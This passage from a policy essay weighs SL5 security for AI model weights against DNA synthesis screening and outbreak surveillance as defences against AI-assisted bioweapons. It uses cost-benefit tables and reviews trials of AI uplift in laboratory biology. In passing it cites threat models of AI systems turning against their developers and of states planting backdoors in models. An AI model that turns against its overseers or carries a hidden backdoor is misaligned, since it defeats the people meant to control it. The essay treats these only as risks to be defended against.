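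National laws may not be enough. By IFP's count, the United States has 25% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, China 33% and the EU 11%. Perfect compliance in the United States and the EU would cover only 36% of suppliers, well below the level at which large benefits begin in IFP's model. Adding China would raise coverage to 69%. Voluntary screening by some companies elsewhere raises these figures, and the number of companies may not reflect how much DNA they sell. But China's participation looks nearly essential, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* proposes putting screening on the agenda of US-China AI talks.

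Even without a treaty, purchasing rules may lead some foreign suppliers to screen orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that companies abroad may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. IFP spoke to at least one German supplier that had bought better screening software for this reason.

### What each measure can stop

Screening mainly obstructs individuals and small groups, because a state with a weapons programme can make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a company. RAND also expects EU screening to work best against casual or opportunistic misuse, though it would force determined attackers to make more attempts. Screening would therefore help if a stolen model leaked to amateurs, but would do very little if the state that stole it used it.

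Surveillance can detect an outbreak regardless of who made the virus, but only after the virus has been released and people are ill. An attack in many cities at once would leave officials less time to respond than a single outbreak would. Weight security comes earliest, because it aims to prevent the theft of the model. It does not protect against natural epidemics, accidents in laboratories that never used AI, or attackers who use open-weight models.

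Screening and surveillance also avoid a timing problem in the precautionary case for SL5, which has to be in place before a model is stolen. A government can begin screening after the theft and still stop some of the people who obtained the model. The American screening policy should be fully in force by October 2027, while an SL5 facility begun now might open at the end of 2029 if construction took three years. Screening would then have two years to reduce the danger before the facility opened.

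### How biodefence changes the value of weight security

If screening stops half the people who would misuse a leaked model, preventing the leak is worth half as much. In the earlier example, SL5 cost $3 billion a year and saved about $0.8 billion by stopping leaks to lone attackers. To break even, it also had to remove a one-in-10,000 annual chance that the state's own use of the model would cause an epidemic.

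The table shows what SL5 would be worth, in billions of dollars a year, if screening stopped half the lone attackers and earlier detection cut deaths from any outbreak by a fifth. The assumption about screening is close to the result of the 80% coverage example.

| Biodefence in place | Leaks to lone attackers | The state's own use | Total value of SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
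| Screening | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Earlier detection | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Both | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

With both measures in place, SL5 costs $0.9 billion a year more than it saves. To break even again, it would have to remove a chance of about 1.5 in 10,000 that the state's use would cause an epidemic, instead of one in 10,000. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about this chance. Good biodefence would therefore weaken the biological case for SL5 without settling whether SL5 is justified, and most of the remaining case would depend on the risk from state weapons programmes.

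SL5 does much less to reduce the value of screening. At Righetti's price per death, his baseline without AI amounts to about $17.5 billion a year. In the example, leaks of stolen models add about $1 billion a year without SL5 and $0.2 billion with it. Screening that stopped half of all lone attackers would save about $9.3 billion a year without SL5 and $8.8 billion with it. These savings may be too high, because some companies already screen and Righetti's estimate of the practical obstacles may partly account for that. But the imbalance would remain with a lower baseline, because most of the danger from lone attackers in the example does not come from theft. A government that could choose only SL5 or screening to reduce the danger from lone attackers should choose screening.

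The measures can also support one another, because any delay gained through weight security is more useful if officials use the time to finish a screening system. SL5 would probably arrive too late to gain time for the current push for screening laws, but cheaper improvements, such as limits on outgoing data, could help now.

### Whether the money could move

Funding biodefence instead of weight security would require someone to control both budgets, but at present AI companies pay for their own security and governments pay for most public health. If Anthropic cancelled a restricted computing cluster, it would keep the money, which would not go to a health ministry for wastewater monitoring. A company could donate the savings, and philanthropists already pay for free screening tools, but no company is obliged to do so.

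If the government owned the secure data centres, as Nevo proposes, legislators would face a more direct choice between the two programmes because both would draw on public money, though the funds would probably still come through different departments and congressional committees. On these figures, a legislator who cared only about biological risk should fund NIST's screening work and better surveillance before voting for SL5.

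Political attention is harder to divide, since a few officials and legislators handle much of the work on both AI and biology. Screening has an advantage here because it has broad support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening. According to ChinaTalk, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed. Their support is useful, but the companies that make DNA would bear most of the burden of screening, so a developer's support for it should not count as a substitute for protecting its own weights.

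## The case for combining biological risk with other reasons

Screening and surveillance would not stop a foreign government from using a stolen model for cyberattacks or AI research. Some people who want security against states therefore do not expect biological risk alone to justify it. They argue for it mainly on grounds of national power, and count a lower chance of a man-made epidemic as an added benefit.

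### What leading proponents emphasise

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a set of technical requirements, for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. They describe "an AI lab approaching fully automated AI R&D" as a primary use case. They argue that a model at that stage would be more useful for speeding up its developer's research than for serving customers, and that rival states would have strong reasons to steal or disrupt it. Their description of the threat includes theft, sabotage and AI systems that turn against their developers, but not biological weapons.

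Nevo begins his 2025 proposal with the role of AI in the economy, defence, software and cybersecurity. He mentions biological weapons only when criticising the security commitments of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), he thinks a national AI project would need SL5 only if it were so strategically important that stopping top-priority state operations was critical.

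American officials make a similar case. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that the FBI director, Kash Patel, responded by saying that protecting AI secrets is essential to economic strength and national security.

This emphasis may partly reflect the audience, since American policymakers are likely to respond to arguments about American power. But it means that doubts about biological uplift don't weaken most of the proponents' case.

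### The other reasons

A stolen model could help a state break into computer networks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was strengthening the protection and encryption of its weights, so concern about cyberattacks has already led to better weight security.

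Google is less convinced that this danger calls for protection against states. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that well-resourced states might want such a model, but recommends security below SL3. Google reasons that automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm from a theft, so higher security probably wouldn't justify the burden on innovation.

Google is more worried about automated AI research. A thief who stole a model that can do researchers' work could, with enough computing power, use it to build better models, and might quickly reach capabilities more dangerous than the stolen ones. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, according to Thiergart and colleagues. But how much a state would gain depends on its computing power, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing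 power as China.

An attacker might also alter a model without stealing it. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government planting a backdoor, a hidden means of control, for use in wartime. But SL5 may be less effective against tampering than against copying. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues judged that even the best available defences against malicious training data were not enough to stop sophisticated attackers.

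Finally, a theft could end the United States' lead in AI. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. But protecting the weights secures only part of that lead. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Employees can also take ideas with them. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes the January conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

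Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, accepts that protecting most research ideas would be too burdensome, because people can memorise them and pass them on in a sentence. He still considers weights worth protecting, because they are easier to guard and a distilled copy may not match the original. This is a sound reason to start with the weights, but for anyone who values a lead in AI, the benefit is only the part of that lead that weight security would preserve.

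### Several benefits from one system

An isolated data centre costs about the same whether a thief wants the model for making a biological weapon or for research. When one system protects against several harms, a government should compare its total cost with its total benefit, so no single benefit has to cover the whole cost.

In the earlier example, SL5 cost $3 billion a year and saved about $0.8 billion by preventing leaks to lone attackers. The other two figures in this table are invented.

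| Harm that SL5 reduces | Benefit a year |
|---|---|
| Epidemics caused by lone attackers with a leaked model | $0.8 billion |
| Cyberattacks using a stolen model | $0.7 billion |
| Loss of the lead in AI research | $2 billion |

None of these benefits alone covers the cost of SL5. Together they total $3.5 billion, which makes SL5 worth buying. Without the biological benefit, the total falls to $2.7 billion, which is less than the cost.

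Biological risk can change the decision only if the other benefits of SL5 are worth between $2.2 billion and $3 billion a year, just short of the cost. Above that range, SL5 would be worthwhile without biology, and below it, adding biology would not be enough. Anyone who argues that biology should decide the question therefore also needs an estimate of the other benefits.

Some costs serve only one purpose. A dam can both control floods and generate electricity, but only the electricity needs turbines, so it should be worth at least what they cost. Similarly, Thiergart and colleagues would base some of SL5's building requirements on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. Suppose extra defences against sabotage cost $0.4 billion a year and prevent $0.3 billion of harm. The whole package's benefits would still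 exceed its costs, but the developer would do better to leave those defences out.

### Testing each step up in security

A developer can also buy partial protection. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a LessWrong post, argues that the level of security matters even for a company that cannot stop the most serious state operations. Each increase in security should therefore justify its own extra cost.

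Suppose a developer at SL3 faces the 30% annual chance of state theft from the earlier example, SL4 cuts that chance to 10%, and SL5 cuts it to 5%. SL4 adds $0.6 billion a year to the developer's costs, and SL5 adds another $2.4 billion. For the step from SL2 to SL3, suppose better security removes a 5% annual chance that criminals steal the weights, and that 30% of such thefts would lead to a leak because criminals want to sell copies. All figures in the table are in billions of dollars a year.

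| Step | Extra cost | Biological benefit | Other benefits | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 to SL3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| SL3 to SL4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 2.16 | 2.83 |
| SL4 to SL5 | 2.4 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The benefit of reducing biological risk easily exceeds the cost of SL3 and barely exceeds the cost of SL4. For the step from SL4 to SL5, it covers only 7% of the cost, and all the reasons together cover only 30%. When all the reasons are counted, moving directly from SL3 to SL5 still appears worthwhile, with $3.5 billion in benefits for $3 billion in costs, but only because the large net benefit of SL4 masks the net loss on SL5.

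This result depends heavily on how well SL4 works against a determined state. RAND defined SL4 by its ability to stop routine state operations, so a top-priority operation might defeat it. If SL4 cut the chance of theft only from 30% to 25%, most of the benefit would come from SL5. Moving from SL4 to SL5 would then return $2.83 billion at a cost of $2.4 billion, but the benefits from biology alone would no longer cover the total cost of either level. Better evidence on how SL4 performs could therefore matter more to the decision than another reason for SL5.

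Developers already set security levels by capability, but they don't give the costs. The table compares Google's April 2026 recommendations with those in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Both companies present these as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its own unilaterally.

| What the model can do | Google | Anthropic |
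|---|---|---|
| Help small or modestly funded groups with biological weapons | SL2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help well-funded teams develop novel biological weapons | No separate threshold | Roughly SL4 |
| Greatly assist cyberattacks | SL2+ | No separate threshold |
| Substantially or dramatically speed up AI research | SL3 | Roughly SL4 |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4 | Roughly SL4 |

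SL2+ is Google's own level, which consists of SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* described it as an improvement on the 2025 recommendation, but noted that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

Neither company recommends SL5 for any of these capabilities, so anyone who argues for SL5 on combined grounds is going further than both. Google also assesses each threshold separately. It would still recommend only SL2+ for a model that reached both its biological and its cyber threshold, even if the two dangers together justified SL3. Supporters of combining the reasons can fairly object to this. Google notes that protection against theft generally helps with both misuse and AI research risks, but it has no rule for adding those benefits.

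### What can go wrong when reasons are combined

Weak reasons are easy to miss in a long list. Once the combined benefits exceed the cost, people have little incentive to check whether the biological estimate is sound, and advocates can stress whichever danger frightens a particular audience. Combining reasons can also justify more security than any one of them supports alone, as the step from SL4 to SL5 shows.

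Advocates may also count one theft several times. If they gave each of the three reasons a separate 30% chance of theft, they would calculate a 66% chance of at least one theft. But a state that steals one model for three purposes has committed one theft, and the chance is still 30%. The harms can overlap too. If $0.6 billion of the value of the AI lead came from cyber capabilities already counted, the total benefit of SL5 would fall to $2.9 billion, just below its cost.

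Other mistakes would affect all three estimates at once, because each depends on how likely a theft is, how much SL5 reduces that chance and how soon rivals would catch up anyway. If SL5 prevented half as many thefts as expected, the total would fall from $3.5 billion to about $1.8 billion. The three reasons are therefore much less reassuring than three independent pieces of evidence would be.

*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that better security may lead countries to race harder to build advanced AI, because the winner could keep rivals from stealing it. The post does not claim that this is likely, but if it happened, the government would have to weigh the added danger against the benefit of protecting the lead.

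Officials who win support for SL5 by warning of epidemics also risk losing legislators' trust. If later trials show that AI models give would-be attackers little help, legislators may dismiss the warnings about cyberattacks too, even though the evidence for those is separate. The damage would be worst if officials had known all along that biology was a minor part of their case.

### Pricing each reason separately

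Supporters can answer most of these objections by publishing a separate estimate for each reason. Each estimate would name the thief, the harm and how long the advantage would last, and would include the cost of any security measures needed only for that reason. Anyone could then remove a doubtful reason and see whether the decision changed.

In the three-line example, SL5 is worth buying only if all three estimates are roughly right, because removing any one of the reasons makes it a bad purchase. If a trial later discredited the biological claim, an honest supporter would have to give up SL5 in this example, even though the other two estimates still held. That is a drawback of pricing the reasons separately, but it would make officials' warnings about the remaining dangers easier to believe.

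Estimating each benefit separately will not settle everything, because the strategic lead is probably both the largest benefit and the hardest to estimate, with much of the evidence about foreign espionage kept secret. The lead's value also differs between countries. A theft that moves an advantage from the United States to China is a loss to Americans, but a government elsewhere may not see it that way. Pandemic deaths are a loss to every country, including the one that stole the weights. Biological risk may therefore matter more in international talks than its share of the benefits in an American estimate suggests.

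### When biology would be enough alone

Some people expect future models to pose enough biological risk to justify protection against states without any other reason. A model that helps a well-funded team create a new kind of pathogen might be that dangerous. Anthropic's recommendations partly support this view. Its CB-2 threshold describes a model that could replace one of a few hundred leading specialists for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, helping it make weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. For such a model, Anthropic recommends roughly the same protection as for automated AI research.

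That level is SL4, but Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. If those attackers included a leading state willing to make the theft a top priority, the same reasoning would support SL5. This argument does not apply to Google's framework, because its biological threshold covers only people with low to medium resources.

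Biological risk alone would justify the cost of the last step in the level-by-level example only if SL5 prevented an average of at least $48 billion of biological harm for each theft it stopped. At the earlier figure of $22 trillion for an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths, each theft would need about a 1-in-460 chance of causing such an epidemic that would not otherwise have happened. For an epidemic as deadly as COVID-19, the chance would need to be about 1 in 5,500.

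Those chances are small enough to take the argument seriously, but several things would have to be true for a theft to pose that much risk. The model would have to supply expertise that whoever held the copy could not get elsewhere, and keep that advantage long enough for them to finish a weapon. They would also have to release the pathogen or lose control of it, and SL5 would have to stop thefts that SL4 would not.

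Anthropic judges that even Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2. A supporter of SL5 can reply that a facility begun now would protect the models of 2029 or later. The argument then depends on whether a model will reach CB-2 by then, and how far ahead of freely available models it will be.

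## What trials of AI assistance in biology show, and what standard of proof they should meet

Researchers can measure how much existing models help people, but they can't yet test the models of 2029. The best evidence comes from controlled trials, in which some participants use AI and others have only the internet. Most of these trials study novices, but the case for SL5 depends largely on what a state's experts would gain.

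### The largest laboratory trial

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 153 participants, mostly undergraduates. Half had a background in biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main methods. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

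Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The tasks were separate exercises with safe materials, so nobody carried out the whole process.

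Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Other measures favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks (two were outside the core sequence). In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but the difference was statistically significant only among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, a significant difference across all participants. The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, so positive results on one of them are weak evidence. The AI group's higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked may be stronger evidence.

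After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore moderately hinder success or more than double it, though the estimated chance of some benefit was about 86%. For the three core tasks together, they estimated a factor of only 1.3. Compounding 1.4 over three tasks would overstate the effect as a near tripling, because the same able people probably tend to succeed at every task.

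The trial was carefully run. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed samples did not know which group had produced them. Two funders had advisory seats but no authority over the design. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The models ran without safety classifiers, so they were more like a stolen copy than the public service.

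### What gain the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The tasks were much harder than expected, which left only nine successes to compare. They calculated afterwards that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that, with five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or about 17%, for a statistically significant result. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, AI would have had to raise the true success rate from 6.6% to about 22%, a gain of 15 percentage points. The researchers' own power figures imply that a slightly smaller gain, around 12 points, would have been enough. The trial could easily have missed a smaller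 benefit.

The AI group did 1.4 points worse, and a standard 95% interval, again calculated from the group sizes, runs from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. Righetti's main AI scenario assumes that a model raises the success rate of science graduates by ten points within three months. The trial is therefore evidence against that scenario for the models of mid-2025, although its participants had less time and mostly had not graduated. It was partly luck that the interval excluded a ten-point gain, because the trial had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a true gain of that size.

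The result rules out less in relative terms, because the interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. In Righetti's scenario, the share of science graduates who are capable rises elevenfold, from 1% to 11%. The trial is strong evidence against an effect that large, but it doesn't rule out a doubling, which would still matter in a population of 20 million graduates. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about right.

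Other trials with people have been much smaller. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine exercise with bacteria. Those with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. If each group had five people, reaching significance would have required four successes with AI and none without. In 2024, RAND and OpenAI each tested older models on written planning and also found no statistically significant benefit.

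### Much larger gains on a computer

Novices gain far more from AI when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no biological experience eight sets of difficult problems, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87) is based on a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold.

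On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The models alone usually scored higher still, so the novices were not making full use of them.

The study had only 57 participants. Ten of them, from outside the sciences, answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 typically did one coding or design task each. The range around the result is narrow enough to show a real benefit on these problems, but results from ten people are weak evidence about novices in general.

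AI gave no benefit on one long virology design task, where the group with it scored 53% and the group without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave both groups the key paper. If so, much of the value of AI lies in finding and explaining the right source. A state's scientists, who know their own literature, would gain less from that kind of help than a novice would.

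### Why written tests and laboratory work diverge

The questions in a written test are clear and usually written by an expert in technical language. A novice in a laboratory, by contrast, may not know what has gone wrong, which detail matters or whether the model's answer makes sense. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. People who used AI more did no better at the cell task. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because some manual skills are easier to copy from a video than to learn by reading.

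The chance of failure also grows with each step of a procedure. A person who has an 80% chance of getting each of ten steps right has only an 11% chance of getting all ten right. Help with some steps may therefore let people get further, as it did in the trial, without many more of them finishing.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) complicates the conclusion, which many people drew from the trial, that hands-on skill is the real barrier. It re-examines the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on how participants chose DNA pieces and a way to join them, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly. Many of them had asked for several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method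 in their final attempt.

Twelve people completed the DNA task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29 who chose correctly. The second figure is the better measure of success at the physical work. If good advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly may have been more able, but it shows how much bad advice could have held the group back.

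Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Repeating the trial today might well show more uplift. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the best public measurement is of models more than a year old.

Current models still have weaknesses that written tests miss. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the decisions made in those projects. This scoring may penalise sensible alternatives to those decisions, and each agent tried each of the 20 tasks only once. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment,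 although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge to do so. If that pattern is general, experts may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can supply the hint.

### The missing trial of experts

This matters a great deal for SL5 because a trial in which students struggle to keep cells alive gives almost no information about how much a model would help a state's trained biologists.

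Developers have done little to fill the gap. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that only one of the seven companies surveyed, Anthropic, had reported a trial with human participants. Each group in that trial had eight to ten people, who spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. With groups of ten, even three successes in one group and none in the other would not be a statistically significant difference.

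Anthropic has since tested people with more expertise. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers one uplift trial on creative biology and another on virology protocols. In a later trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote clearly better plans with the model than with the internet alone, but graders found none of the plans fully workable. This is the most relevant published evidence on experts, but it still concerns written plans. Hong and colleagues' trial is a reason not to assume that better answers on paper lead to better results in the laboratory.

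Anthropic used both human-run and automated tests on Mythos 5.1 before judging that the model fell short of CB-2. Much of that judgement rests on the opinions of a few experts. They may be right, but their opinions do not provide the measured comparison that a randomised trial would.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that compares experts with and without AI. The nearest substitute is a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 helped to design more than 36,000 protein experiments in an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the cost of the protein fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record. But the human team improved the DNA and the cell material while also giving GPT-5 better tools, and there was no comparison team working without AI. The project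 shows that a model can contribute to serious laboratory work, but not how much GPT-5 contributed.

Anthropic has become less sure that its models cannot help experts with dangerous biological research. In a September 2026 report on misuse, it said that older models such as Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with such research. The report, as quoted in Greek in myportal.gr's *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, says that the evidence for current models is no longer certain and that the company cannot give the same assurance.

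The report also describes skilled people looking for such help. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, a scientist used Claude in May to prepare a grant application for work that could make a virus more dangerous, and Anthropic found signs that the work was meant for a military research body. Anthropic could not always tell weapons work from medical research in such cases. These cases suggest that some scientists whose work may serve a military find the models useful enough to try, but this is much weaker evidence than measured uplift.

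### Four standards of proof

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether it is enough to act on, partly because they have different standards of proof in mind. The table applies four common standards to the evidence as of late 2026.

| Standard | Help for novices | Help for a state's experts | Main error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger not ruled out | Met | Met | Protecting needlessly |
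| More likely than not | Probably met for some help, open for a large gain | Probably met for written plans, unknown in the laboratory | Neglecting unlikely catastrophes |
| Demonstrated added harm | Not met | Not met | Protecting too late |
| Damage threshold | Met for cheap protection, doubtful for SL5 | Unknown | Either, depending on the estimates |

One standard is that **danger has not been ruled out**. Anthropic applied it when it placed Opus 4 under ASL-3. Current evidence easily meets this standard for novices, since Anthropic now judges that its best models have CB-1 capabilities, and its September statement meets it for skilled users too. But without a trial of experts, nobody could rule out expert uplift, however small it really was.

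**More likely than not** is the standard of proof in civil cases. The claim that a leading model of 2026 gives novices some help in a laboratory probably meets it, given the 86% estimate for weaker models and the later improvements in advice. The claim that stealing that model would lead to an epidemic fails by a wide margin. A 1% chance of two million deaths would also fail, although almost everyone would want a government to act on it. The standard is therefore reasonable for claims about what a model can do, but not for claims about whether disaster will follow.

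NTIA came close to a standard of **demonstrated added harm** in 2024, when it compared open-weight models with other available tools. For theft, this standard requires evidence that a stolen model gives more help than the models anyone can download. No published laboratory trial has made that comparison, because the control groups have used the internet without AI.

Meeting this standard also takes too long to guide decisions about theft. Hong and colleagues began their trial in late June 2025 and published in February 2026, almost eight months later, and four new leading models appeared while the trial was running. If open-weight models are about four months behind, a leading model's advantage over them may disappear before a trial has proved it.

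Under a **damage threshold**, a measure is justified once the expected harm it prevents exceeds a set sum, such as its cost. Anterola and colleagues proposed thresholds of this kind, but found too little evidence to set a number for biology. This approach uses all the evidence without requiring certainty about any part of it, but changing a single input, such as using Righetti's average instead of his median, can change the answer.

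Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the company's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on ruling a capability in or out and more on overall risk. This approach is more informative in hard cases, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has met its own standard unless it also publishes a number.

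### How the standard should vary with the measure

The best standard of proof depends on how much would be lost by acting on a false alarm. Weak evidence can be enough when the loss would be small, but the standard should rise with the loss.

The step-by-step example in the previous section shows how much more. It assumed that the stolen model met the conditions of Righetti's main AI scenario, including the ten-point gain for novices. If the model only might meet them, each biological benefit must be multiplied by the probability that it does. Dividing a step's cost by its full benefit then gives the probability at which the step breaks even. The last column uses the rough average of Righetti's simulations, which is about four times his median.

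| Step | Certainty needed, using the median | Certainty needed, using the average |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 to SL3 | 20% | 5% |
| SL3 to SL4 | 90% | About 22% |
| SL4 to SL5 | More than 100% | More than 100% |

A danger that nobody can rule out is almost enough to justify the step to SL3. Justifying the step to SL4 takes anything from a modest probability to near certainty that AI helps novices. But even complete proof of that would not justify the step from SL4 to SL5 in this example, because too few thefts remain to be prevented and too few of them lead to a leak. The inputs are mostly invented, and a much higher chance of leaks would change the last row. Still, the example suggests that people who cite the Active Site trial for or against SL5 are relying on the wrong evidence. The case for SL5 depends more on how much AI helps experts, and nobody has that result.

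The standard of proof also depends on whether a decision can be reversed. Righetti, who helped to run the trial, reflects on it in a piece published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. He suggests large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. He argues that this schedule is tolerable when a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, but not when nobody can undo the decision. Nobody can recover stolen weights, so waiting for the next trial is riskier for decisions about securing them than for decisions about the rules on using a model.

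The cost of a false alarm also depends on how much of the spending can be recovered. If a strict access rule costs $100 million a year and a trial six months later shows it was unnecessary, the mistake has cost $50 million. If a government has already built a $20 billion data centre by then, it can't recover most of the money.

METR's post distinguishes between starting to develop a safeguard and needing it to work reliably, a distinction that fits weight security well. If a danger has not been ruled out, that is reason enough to limit outgoing data, tighten access and design an SL5 facility, since these steps are either cheap compared with the full facility or easy to reverse. Building the facility on biological grounds should require evidence that the model would probably help experts substantially, and some evidence that a hostile state would use it. It should not require proof of added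 harm, because that proof would come too late.

### A trial result that should change minds

A better trial of novices would compare three groups. One would have the internet, a second would also have the best open-weight model, and a third would have an unrestricted copy of the best closed model. The difference between the second and third groups would show how much more novices could do with a stolen model.

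If 10% of people succeeded with the open-weight model and 20% with the closed one, each group would need about 175 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly 525 people across three groups. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, most of it fixed, so a trial three times as large should cost less than $6 million, or 0.03% of the $20 billion assumed for an SL5 facility. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, since the first trial occupied four people for more than a year.

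Righetti gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that future trials might find. If novices with the closed model did 15 points better than those with the open-weight one, sceptics should accept that a leak after a theft would add real danger, and developers should treat SL4 as urgent. If both AI groups instead beat the internet group by the same 15 points, AI would be dangerous but theft would add little danger, so the money should go to DNA screening and outbreak detection.

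For SL5, the trial has to use experts. Teams of experienced scientists would spend several months on difficult but harmless projects that resemble the hard parts of weapons work. Each team would use one of the same two models, either the best open-weight model or an unrestricted closed one, and judges would decide whether it had succeeded without knowing which. If half the teams succeeded with the open-weight model and 80% with the closed one, about 35 teams in each group would be enough to detect the gain reliably. If a repeat against the next open-weight release found a gain as large, that should persuade sceptics that a state could get something by stealing a closed model that it could not soon get for free, though it would not show that the state wanted a pandemic weapon.

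A trial that found no difference between the two kinds of team would be harder to interpret. It would need nearly 200 teams in each group to bring the margin of error down to ten percentage points. Few countries could recruit that many experts, so supporters of SL5 could argue that a smaller trial had missed a moderate effect. Measuring how long each team takes to reach each stage would get more information from fewer teams.

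Supporters and sceptics should both commit to how they will interpret a trial before the results arrive. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, and METR's post recommends registering predictions too. A developer or government could also publish which result would lead it to build, wait or stop. Otherwise sceptics will dismiss a large gain because the exercise was artificial, and supporters will dismiss a small one because the model tested was out of date.

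## What expert and forecaster estimates can support

Nobody has run the trial of experts needed for SL5, so a government that wants a figure for biological risk today has to ask people for an estimate. Expert elicitation is a structured survey that asks specialists for numerical probabilities. Several such surveys have covered man-made epidemics. Respondents to one also predicted the result of the Active Site trial, which provides a rare check on their judgement.

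### The risk with and without safeguards

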